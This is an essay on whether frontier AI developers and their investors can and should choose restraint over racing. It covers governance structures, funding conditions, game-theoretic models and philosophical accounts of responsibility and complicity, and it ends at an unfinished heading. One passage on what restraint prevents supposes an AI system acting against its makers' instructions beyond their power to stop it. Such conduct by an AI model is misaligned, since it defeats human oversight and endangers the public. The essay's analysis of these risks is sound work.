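# The responsibility of AI developers and their investors in choosing between restraint and competition

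## Who chooses between restraint and competition, and what the choice is

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training these models takes so much computing power that the companies depend heavily on investors' money. Developers and investors repeatedly have to choose between competition, which means trying to stay ahead of rivals, and restraint, which here means giving up speed, capability, release or revenue that a developer could have had in order to lower a risk to others. This choice raises an ethical question about what they owe to everyone else, and a largely economic one about whether any of them could hold back for long while the others did not. The two questions are hard to separate because it makes little sense to blame a company for failing to do what it could not have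 done.

Critics outside the industry have asked for a slowdown for years. On 12 September 2026, the heads of four developers also backed one, all within nine hours, as Berkowitz recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of pacing, which means advancing capability only as fast as safety work advances. The opposite is racing, which means developing as fast as one can. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, though Berkowitz left open whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant.

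### The developers and who controls them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and so had to publish its governance arrangements in detail. Its seven co-founders hold a single special share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Ordinary shareholders split the remaining 49.9%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

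The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their stake in the company, which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts at about 10%. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, it told investors to expect decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Outside shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders, whether the founders want to give up revenue for safety or to race. The only internal check is the trust, through the directors it picks.

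OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace any of them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of it, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. Later funding rounds will have changed those shares. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, interprets its terms as giving the Foundation the power to stop a model's release.

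The Foundation's power to stop a model is strong on paper, but its directors would mostly have to overrule themselves to use it. Under the 2025 arrangement, all but one of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, and a second was due to leave that board within a year while staying at the Foundation. The Foundation's wealth is also nearly all OpenAI equity, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 according to a tax filing reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), so stopping a model for safety reasons might well reduce the charity's own assets.

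Control is more conventional at other developers. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Alphabet has the final say over its choices. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and the Straits Times reports that SpaceX's listing in June 2026 concentrated power with Musk. Meta pushed back for years against shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter, according to the same article. Chinese developers are also competing, and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion in October, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

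### The financiers

A financier, here, is anyone whose money lets a developer build. OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 included nearly every kind. The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation* lists venture funds such as Andreessen Horowitz, state-backed funds (Singapore's Temasek, Abu Dhabi's MGX), asset managers such as Fidelity, and individuals who together put in more than $3 billion through their banks. A syndicate of lenders also made available a credit line of about $4.7 billion. A public listing brings in people who never made a decision about AI, through index-tracking funds that buy whatever their index contains. The Khaleej Times cites an estimate that these funds would take up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered by the end of the year.

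The largest investments come from companies that also sell to the developers. Amazon promised OpenAI up to $50 billion in the March round, and OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's own chips, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. Some of these companies also compete with the developers. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes their stakes as hedges on their own AI work. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and a share of Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, sells it cloud computing and builds its own models, including seven unveiled at its 2026 Build conference, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

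Few of these investors can give a developer orders. Anthropic's strategic partners, for example, mostly hold shares without ordinary voting rights. But investors can attach conditions to their money. Of Amazon's $50 billion, $35 billion reportedly depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching "artificial general intelligence", roughly a system as able as people across most kinds of work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026). Such a condition gives a developer no reward for waiting. Governments may also become investors. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) relays a report that Altman suggested Washington take 5% of each leading US developer, which would make the government a part-owner of companies it might have to restrain.

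### Why developers compete, and what restraint is meant to prevent

The most obvious reason is money. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it needs investors who believe in its future. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its listing raised more. It can therefore afford a short delay. Paying the other $825 billion or so depends on growth that a long delay would put at risk, and a founders' majority of the votes doesn't provide the money.

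AI developers use revenue to buy computing power, which helps them build better models that bring in more revenue. Staff are part of this cycle too, and OpenAI gives attracting and keeping talent as one reason for its present corporate form. A developer that falls behind may see the cycle reverse, and leads are small. Amodei said in an Associated Press report carried by WPXI that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

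Some of the reasons for competing are not commercial. Amodei opposes a halt to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic's founders were at OpenAI but doubted that it was on a safe path, so they started a competitor, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Restraint is meant to prevent several kinds of harm. One is misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Another is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its makers' instructions and they cannot stop it. Developers also worry about recursive self-improvement, where AI systems speed up AI research until each generation builds the next with little human involvement. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that within four years models had gone from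 barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic invited to review its internal data, estimated in autumn 2026 that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. That estimate covers one company and one kind of task. If it holds more widely, it strengthens the case for both restraint and competition, because faster research leaves less time to find a model's faults and also makes a few months' lead more valuable.

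### The forms restraint can take

A developer can hold back at several points between planning a model and selling it:

- Delaying training: Anthropic moved the first and most expensive stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027.
- Withholding a release: Anthropic is keeping some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.
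- Limiting access: Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at cybersecurity, only through a restricted programme.
- Limiting its own use of a model: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic says it will not use that model for research on making later ones more capable.
- Slowing the whole industry by agreement: OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) floated a collective limit on how much frontier capability may grow each year.
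- Leaving the field: Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The same restraint can be unilateral, meaning that a developer keeps to it whatever its rivals do; conditional, meaning that the developer promises it only if named rivals do the same; or mandated, meaning that the law requires it and a public body enforces it. Anthropic's 14-day wait is unilateral. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, which would be mandated restraint. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports his reasoning that voluntary steps by single companies are not enough and only a law can make all developers comply. Mandated restraint already has a loose precedent. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off access to its most advanced models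 to comply with a US export-control directive, and by the start of July it was about to restore access.

Each kind of voluntary restraint has an obvious weakness. An earlier Anthropic pledge applied only if every rival joined, and the Tech Trenches newsletter dismissed it as one the company would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. The later delay in training needs no rival's consent, but the newsletter points out that Anthropic alone decides when it ends and that outsiders cannot check the dates. Even restraint without conditions tends to have a limit. Amodei holds that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows.

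### Two pictures of the competition

Whether promises to hold back work depends on what each developer would do if it trusted the others to hold back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, has two standard models of this situation.

If two AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. A developer that races wins the market if its rival holds back, and avoids losing it if its rival races too. Both therefore race and end up with a danger that neither wanted. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a developer that fully believed its rival's promise to hold back would still gain by breaking its own. Solving it requires changing what each developer stands to gain, for example through a penalty that a government enforces.

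In an assurance game, each party prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races. A party races only because it fears being the only one to hold back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last once begun, since neither party gains by changing first. The parties lack good evidence about each other, which inspections or published measurements could supply.

OpenAI's public statements fit the assurance game, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to make similar ones, since it too gains when its rivals slow down. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in a post of 30 November 2026 that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers follow comparable standards. They said that its pause in training and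 evaluation in September had come at a "real competitive cost". They also promised to publish OpenAI's progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although rivals could learn from it. The post, as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, asked for shared standards so that the more cautious companies would not fall behind. Publishing figures that help a competitor is somewhat better evidence for the assurance game than asking for standards, because the developer gives up an advantage by doing so.

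### Two questions

Much of the public argument has been about motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win rules that favour his own company, a practice known as regulatory capture. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but held their sincerity against the company, because a safety-minded firm that builds AI makes it look acceptable for anyone to do so. When the four executives endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would prove they were seeking regulatory capture.

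A developer's refusal to hold back would not prove that it is greedy. A well-meaning developer may race if it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and even a purely commercial one may hold back in an assurance game. The first question is therefore whether judging developers to be greedy, well-meaning or trapped helps determine if voluntary restraint is achievable, whether unilateral or conditional on others' restraint.

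The second concerns outside pressure. Berkowitz suggested that the September endorsements might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not set, at a time when data centres were unpopular and legislators facing elections thought a crackdown would win them votes. If outside pressure influences developers, it matters where the people who apply it find one another, and much of that happens on services AI developers own. Musk's companies own X as well as SpaceXAI, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Alphabet owns YouTube. Musk, Meta and Alphabet are therefore platform owners, meaning people or companies that control a service on which many people find, read and contact one another. The question is whether that ownership weakens those who would demand restraint from the owners.

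## What it means to hold a developer or an investor responsible

Calling a developer greedy or trapped is partly a judgement about blame. People are morally responsible for an action when they are open to praise or blame for it. Philosophers usually require that they had enough control over the action and knew enough about it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018).

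### Knowledge, control and a reasonable alternative

To be responsible for a harm, a person must be aware of what they are doing, what makes it wrong, its likely consequences and, on some accounts, something else they could have done. Some philosophers require the person to believe that the specific kind of harm that happened might follow, while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. This matters for AI because nobody can describe in detail how a model that doesn't exist yet would cause a disaster. Hardly any developer would be to blame for one under the stricter requirement, but any executive who has publicly warned of disaster already meets the looser one.

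Ignorance doesn't always excuse people from blame. In the encyclopedia's example, a man at a fitness centre presses a button that he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If he threw away the operating booklet without reading it, he may be to blame for not knowing what the button did, and so for her injury. A developer that released a model without testing it for dangerous abilities would be in a similar position. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) holds executives responsible even if they did not foresee the particular mistake, as long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.

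Thompson is also sceptical of officials who claim they had no choice. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain does choose, though from bad options, so anyone judging him has to specify which alternatives were realistically available.

These conditions give very different results for the chief executive of a frontier developer, a research engineer who helps train its models, and a saver whose pension fund owns some of its shares.

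The chief executive easily meets the knowledge condition. In 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed public warnings about AI, including a statement that ranked the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas. An executive's control is incomplete. Amodei shares control with his co-founders, Altman answers to a board, and competition partly determines how fast both companies move. But Anthropic and OpenAI both paused or postponed some training in 2026, so their executives did have an alternative to racing, for at least a few weeks or months.

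A research engineer may understand the model better than the chief executive does and still not know when the company will release it or with what safeguards. An engineer can't stop a model alone, but can report a fault, refuse a task or resign. Resigning is a reasonable option for someone whose skills are in heavy demand, but less so for someone whose right to live in a country depends on the job. Some employees plainly know enough about the risks. Ethics Unwrapped relays the case of a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance of AI ending life as we know it at 50%. When someone asked why he kept building it, he mentioned his "nice house and car".

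Someone who saves through an index fund meets almost none of the conditions for responsibility. The fund buys a developer's shares automatically, and few people would call a saver negligent for not reading a list of several hundred holdings. Selling would not change what the developer does, and some workplace pensions offer no fund without the shares. The fund manager, who votes those shares for thousands of savers, knows more about the developer and has more influence over it.

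### Many hands

Even if each of these people is responsible for something, their shares of the blame may not account for all of the harm. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Thompson first wrote about government and later extended the problem to companies that spill oil or bring down banks.

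Thompson thinks that neither individual nor organisational blame is adequate alone. Blaming individuals risks punishing people who could not have prevented the outcome, while blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all. He thinks individual responsibility goes further than people assume if the outcome is described narrowly enough. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Likewise, it might be easy to identify who cut short a safety test even if it is impossible to say who caused an AI disaster.

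The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, people's actions combine into an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility for a failure inside one AI company would probably be fragmented, with one engineer answerable for a weak test and an executive for the release date. A void is more likely between companies, because each could have behaved defensibly given what its rivals were doing, and none of them chose the speed of the whole industry.

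Thompson's remedy is to make someone responsible for the organisation's design. Overseers whose job is to find and correct dangerous structures are answerable if they fail to, even when a later disaster has many causes. They need to be both independent and well informed, but Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, since the best information often comes from friendships and experience inside the organisation. OpenAI's boards overlap, which favours information over independence.

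### Degrees of complicity

Investors and employees often contribute to decisions that someone else makes. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that another person commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each of them commits it. Someone who associates with a wrongdoer but contributes nothing to the wrong is not complicit.

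Between those extremes, blame comes in degrees. The scholarly summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula from their 2013 book:

blameworthiness = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on acting voluntarily, knowing that one is contributing and knowing that the project is wrong. B is how bad the main wrong is. C is the size of the contribution, which includes how central it was, how close it was to the harm, whether the contributor could reverse it and whether they helped make the plan. S is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the formula is a way of ranking cases. R multiplies everything, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint deserves no blame. An investor who wants only a return can still deserve some blame, because S appears only in the second term.

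A chief executive who sets a reckless pace would be directly responsible for the wrong. An engineer's contribution is close to the harm, usually voluntary, and central if few others could do the work. An engineer whose employer threatens dismissal acts less freely and deserves less blame. A saver bears almost no responsibility. Large investors fall in between, and they bear more responsibility the more they shape the developer's plans. Amazon, which reportedly attached conditions to most of its money for OpenAI, would bear more than a fund that only bought shares.

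All of this assumes that someone is committing a wrong. Lepora and Goodin were concerned with cases such as aid workers who supply a warlord in order to feed the hungry, where the warlord is obviously doing wrong. With AI, people disagree about whether the project itself is wrong, and the harm may never happen. The formula also has no term for probability, so it can rank the contributors to a reckless project but can't be used to decide whether a project is reckless.

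Their view of compromise is easier to apply. An aid worker who supplies the warlord may be right to do so, as the lesser evil, but still contributes to an evil and should admit it. If racing is wrong, the good intentions of Anthropic's founders might justify joining the race, but the founders would still have contributed to it.

### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that blame was the wrong response to many large harms. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) uses the sweatshop as its main example. A factory owner who pays too little and ignores safety may say, with some truth, that competitors would undercut anyone who behaved better. The retailers and shoppers further up the chain never meet the workers. Young called this structural injustice, in which many people pursue their own aims, mostly within accepted rules, and together put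 large groups under threat of domination or deprivation while others gain.

Young contrasted two ways of assigning responsibility. Under a liability model, the people whose voluntary and informed actions caused a harm are to blame for it. Under her social connection model, everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are at fault. This responsibility mainly concerns the future and extends to practices that everyone regards as normal, and people can meet it only by acting together. She therefore called it political responsibility.

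Competition between AI developers closely resembles Young's example in one respect. The usual answer to the factory owner's excuse is a legal minimum standard, so that decent employers need not fear being undersold, and OpenAI's request for shared safety standards rests on the same reasoning. But the comparison is weaker in another respect, because Young developed her model for processes with so many participants that nobody can trace who caused what. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their decisions leave records, so ordinary blame is easier to assign than in the clothing trade.

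Shared responsibility need not be equal. In *Responsibility for Justice*, the book that she left unfinished, Young proposed four parameters for working out what each person should do. Power is the ability to influence the process, and privilege is how much one benefits from it. Interest is how much one has at stake in changing it, and collective ability is how well placed one is to act with others. The same three people look like this:

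| | Chief executive | Research engineer | Pension-fund saver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Can delay a model and gets a hearing from legislators | Can report faults or withhold scarce skills | Almost none alone |
| Privilege | Very large gains in wealth and status | High pay, often with shares | A small part of a pension |
| Interest | Shares the risk, but gains most from continuing | Shares the risk, but has a career in the industry | Shares the risk and gains little from it |
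| Collective ability | Can negotiate with a few rivals and with governments | Can organise with colleagues who are hard to replace | Can press the fund together with other savers |

Nobody could reasonably blame the saver, but the saver now has a responsibility to act, for example by joining others in asking how the fund votes its shares. The chief executive's responsibility extends beyond keeping one company careful to changing the rules under which all the companies compete.

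Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, distinguishes the parameters for deciding what people should do from Young's test of whether they are responsible at all, which is participation. He argues that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. If he is right, a legislator who has never taken part in AI development might still be responsible for dealing with it.

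Many critics worry that responsibility without blame lets powerful people avoid accountability. A chief executive could accept a share of political responsibility, sign an open letter and carry on as before. The article *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* raises a version of this objection, that Young's model plays down the American public's culpability for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war. Thompson describes a similar failure in the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission set out to learn lessons without blaming individuals, and one of its chairs later admitted that a list of "bad actors" would have broken it up. Thompson thinks that leaving out individual responsibility made the findings a worse guide for later officials.

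Young kept the liability model for people who do specific wrongs, such as managers who hire thugs to beat workers, and added political responsibility to it. She also thought that blame often backfires, because people who feel accused look for someone else to accuse, and in a structural problem they can always find someone. She made this psychological claim about movements that need the cooperation of thousands of firms and millions of shoppers, and it may not apply to a few executives with public reputations to protect.

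Later writers have given blame a larger role. In *With Power Comes Responsibility*, McKeown (2024) distinguishes injustice that nobody intends, injustice that powerful people could reduce but don't, and injustice that they deliberately maintain. She holds that those with the most power are the most culpable. On this account, a developer that races because it cannot trust its rivals is less to blame than one that turns down a workable agreement, and one that lobbies to prevent any agreement is the most to blame. People can also be blamed for failing in their political responsibility if they had the power to help change a dangerous arrangement and did nothing.

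### Leaving or staying

Marin argues in *Structural Responsibility* that people have power to transform unjust structures because of their place inside them. That seems to favour engineers who stay at AI developers over those who leave. But nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left by August 2024, according to a former researcher's count that Ethics Unwrapped cites. Jan Leike, who was among those who left, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

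People often judge such choices using a distinction drawn by the sociologist Max Weber. Under an ethic of conviction, a person acts on their deepest values, and what matters is consistency between intention and action. Under an ethic of responsibility, a person chooses an action by its foreseeable effects and answers for them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Weber. The engineer who resigns may seem to follow conviction, and the one who stays, responsibility.

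An engineer who stays at an AI company and one who resigns can both appeal to consequences. The one who stays expects that a replacement would be less careful and that fewer people would object to a rushed release. The one who leaves expects that staying would speed up the work and make the company look safer than it is, and that a resignation would warn the public. Similarly, the founders who left OpenAI to start Anthropic could claim to be acting responsibly, and so could someone who refused to start a competitor because it would intensify the race. The ethic of responsibility requires each of them to forecast honestly, but there is little evidence about what would have happened otherwise. Because the engineer who stays also keeps a salary, the forecast that favours staying should be examined more closely.

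Weber thought that politics needed people who combined both ethics. They would commit firmly to a cause, take a sober view of what would follow, and accept responsibility even for results they had not intended. For someone at an AI company, that could mean deciding in advance what would make them leave. Amodei has stated such a condition for Anthropic to leave the field, although Anthropic itself would judge whether it had been met.

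### Who may decide the pace

So far the question has been how well developers and investors choose. A separate objection is that the choice doesn't belong to them, however well they make it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training and releasing frontier models exposes people outside the company to a risk of serious harm.
2. How fast developers go affects how large that risk is.
3. Most of the people exposed have not agreed to the risk and cannot avoid it.
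4. Nobody may decide alone how much serious risk other people must bear. Those people, or institutions that answer to them, must have a say.
5. Therefore a developer may not decide the pace alone.

The evidence that the risk is serious is partly expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, more than a third saw at least a 10% chance of a very bad outcome from advanced AI, possibly even human extinction. The survey measures researchers' beliefs, not the danger itself, and others reject the figures. Given this disagreement, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) proposes putting the burden of proof on those who want to build AGI, who would have to show that the risks are manageable without opponents having to show the opposite.

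The fourth premise is the hardest to state correctly. If it required every person's consent, it would forbid driving, which endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. Legislatures manage that risk by setting speed limits, and courts hear claims for damages. The premise is plausible if people can have "a say" through public institutions like these, and the argument then supports regulation rather than a ban.

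The conclusion applies less strongly to slowing down than to speeding up. A company that doesn't release a product leaves other people roughly where they were and normally needs nobody's permission. But people can die because of a delay if AI would have led to a medicine sooner. And if several developers agreed on how fast the whole industry may go, they would be privately deciding a matter that belongs to the public, even if they chose a cautious pace.

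In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published five days after Amodei's September essay, Dave Karpf (2026) argues against leaving this to the industry. He grants that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic listed its shares two months later. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

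Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the plan to place outside evaluators inside each developer. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that banks admit them because the government requires it. Without that backing, he argues, someone would have to pay the evaluators, and they would not be independent if the money came from the developer's own backers. If they earned a fifth of what the developer's staff earned, they would soon apply for jobs there. Karpf expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, its auditor before it collapsed. He argues from analogy rather than from evidence about AI evaluators, but he identifies the same conflict between independence and inside knowledge that Thompson described.

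Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants only the kind of regulation that favours Anthropic. The wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose would bind Anthropic too, although a rule that slows everyone may also protect whoever is ahead.

The obvious reply to Karpf is that someone else has to act because governments have not. Ethics Unwrapped gives several reasons for their inaction as of early 2025. American states compete for AI companies by removing rules, and national politicians are reluctant to hold back US firms against Chinese ones. President Trump had just rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety, and Vice President Vance had promised not to limit AI development on safety grounds. In 2026, Amodei was still asking for a compulsory wait. Yet the export-control directive of June 2026 suggests that the US government can restrain a developer quickly when it wants to.

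If no public body sets the pace of AI development, developers will set it, whether or not they have the right to. Government inaction is therefore a reason for them to hold back voluntarily for now. It does not justify opposing a law that would take this decision away from them, or make racing more legitimate.

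## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

A developer can accept that it has no right to set the pace alone and still refuse to slow down, because it thinks that slowing down would achieve nothing. Rivals would build the same systems at about the same time, and probably with less care. This is the replacement argument, the claim that taking part in a harmful project is permissible because someone else would do the same or worse. For a frontier developer it runs as follows:

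1. If we do not build powerful AI, someone else will, at about the same time.
2. Whoever builds it in our place would be less careful.
3. Our taking part does not speed up the field much.
4. Being at the frontier lets us improve how other developers behave.
5. An act that leaves the outcome no worse than it would otherwise have been is permissible.
6. Therefore we may build powerful AI.

The first four premises are factual, and one can make up for a weakness in another. For example, a developer that speeds up the field a little might offset that by improving its rivals' conduct. The fifth premise is a moral principle, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

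People at Anthropic disagree about how much the case for building advanced AI depends on this argument. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explained his decision to join the company in November 2025. He thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, do not currently justify the risk of building it, and that the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons for rejecting a pause, of which only the first concerns who else might build AI: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and developers can make it safe.

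The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would, his case for building depends on what rivals do. Otherwise, it depends on the benefits and his confidence in safety, and the argument that someone else would build it anyway adds little.

### Acts that make no difference

Philosophers were debating the fifth premise long before the AI industry existed. In a 1975 paper, later translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the research should not happen but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover observes that a hired killer could say the same.

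Glover separates two excuses. One is that an act makes only a small difference. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit feels innocent, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover's principle of divisibility holds that someone who contributes a hundredth of a noticeable harm has done a hundredth of that harm. It applies where harm builds up gradually. If each extra developer makes AI development slightly faster and more dangerous, a developer can't excuse itself by saying that its contribution is small.

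The other excuse is that the act makes no difference at all. Divisibility doesn't refute this, because the total harm stays the same if a replacement would do identical work. Glover doesn't think it helps to ask "what if everyone did that?" either, because the question has to describe the act fully. If every scientist took a weapons job that an equally able scientist would otherwise take, nothing would change, just as nothing changes when one scientist does so.

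Glover himself replies that people who say their act makes no difference have usually not counted all its effects. The scientist could have done useful research elsewhere. Taking the job makes it more respectable among colleagues, while refusing on principle may slightly improve the moral climate of science. Someone who refuses can also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. If these side effects are too weak, as they might be for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, Glover accepts the excuse. He therefore keeps the fifth premise but makes it harder to satisfy, since "the outcome" includes the effect of the example a person sets.

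Bernard Williams rejected this argument for at least some people. His best-known case, reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, concerns George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George objects to chemical weapons, but the colleague points out that the work will continue even if he refuses, and that the other candidate would pursue it with more zeal.

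A utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall effect on well-being, would tell George to accept the weapons research job. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams (1973) thinks this is wrong because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. George's opposition to these weapons may be a commitment he has built his life around. Telling him to set it aside because of what another chemist would do makes his decisions depend on other people's projects, which Williams calls an attack on his integrity.

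Williams does not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept. He wonders how much it matters that the people at risk are present rather than hypothetical or in the future. Developers who build AI to prevent a worse outcome are trying to save people in the future, by means that may not work, so they have a weaker excuse than Jim.

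If a researcher believes that building superintelligence is wrong, integrity is a reason to refuse, no matter how many others would take their place. Integrity is less useful for judging Amodei, who says he entered the field because he thought AI would speed up the search for treatments.

Glover worried that when people refuse to act in order to avoid doing wrong themselves, others may suffer as a result. He was also sceptical of absolute prohibitions, since nobody had explained how to choose which acts to prohibit. Some of Anthropic's critics nevertheless propose an absolute prohibition on building a machine that could kill everyone, whatever a developer's rivals do. Defenders compare a careful developer to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation because the patient would otherwise die. The critics answer that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and the public has not given AI developers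 its consent.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, rejects the fifth premise without appealing to integrity or prohibitions. Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, given the other, so if only the effects of single acts matter, neither X nor Y did wrong. Parfit finds that absurd. He concludes that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

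That requires a way to decide who belongs to the set. Parfit picks the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In another of his cases, X tricks a man into drinking a painful and fatal poison. Y then saves a third person's life in a way that unavoidably kills the poisoned man at once, without pain. Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him, so the group is X alone and Y acts rightly.

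A developer that races because its rivals do is in Y's position only if it would stop once they did. Suppose two developers could each cause a disaster, and one would stop if the other did, but the other would carry on regardless. The second developer could have prevented the disaster by stopping, so by Parfit's test it alone makes up the group. If both would have carried on regardless, the disaster could have been prevented only if both had stopped, so both belong to the group. The replacement argument is therefore a much better excuse for a developer that really would stop if its rivals did.

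Parfit adds that someone can make the best choice given what everyone else is doing and still not do what they ought to do. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better by acting together, and if they could persuade that group to do so, they should. A developer can't meet this demand just by showing that stopping alone would be useless.

### Would rivals fill the gap?

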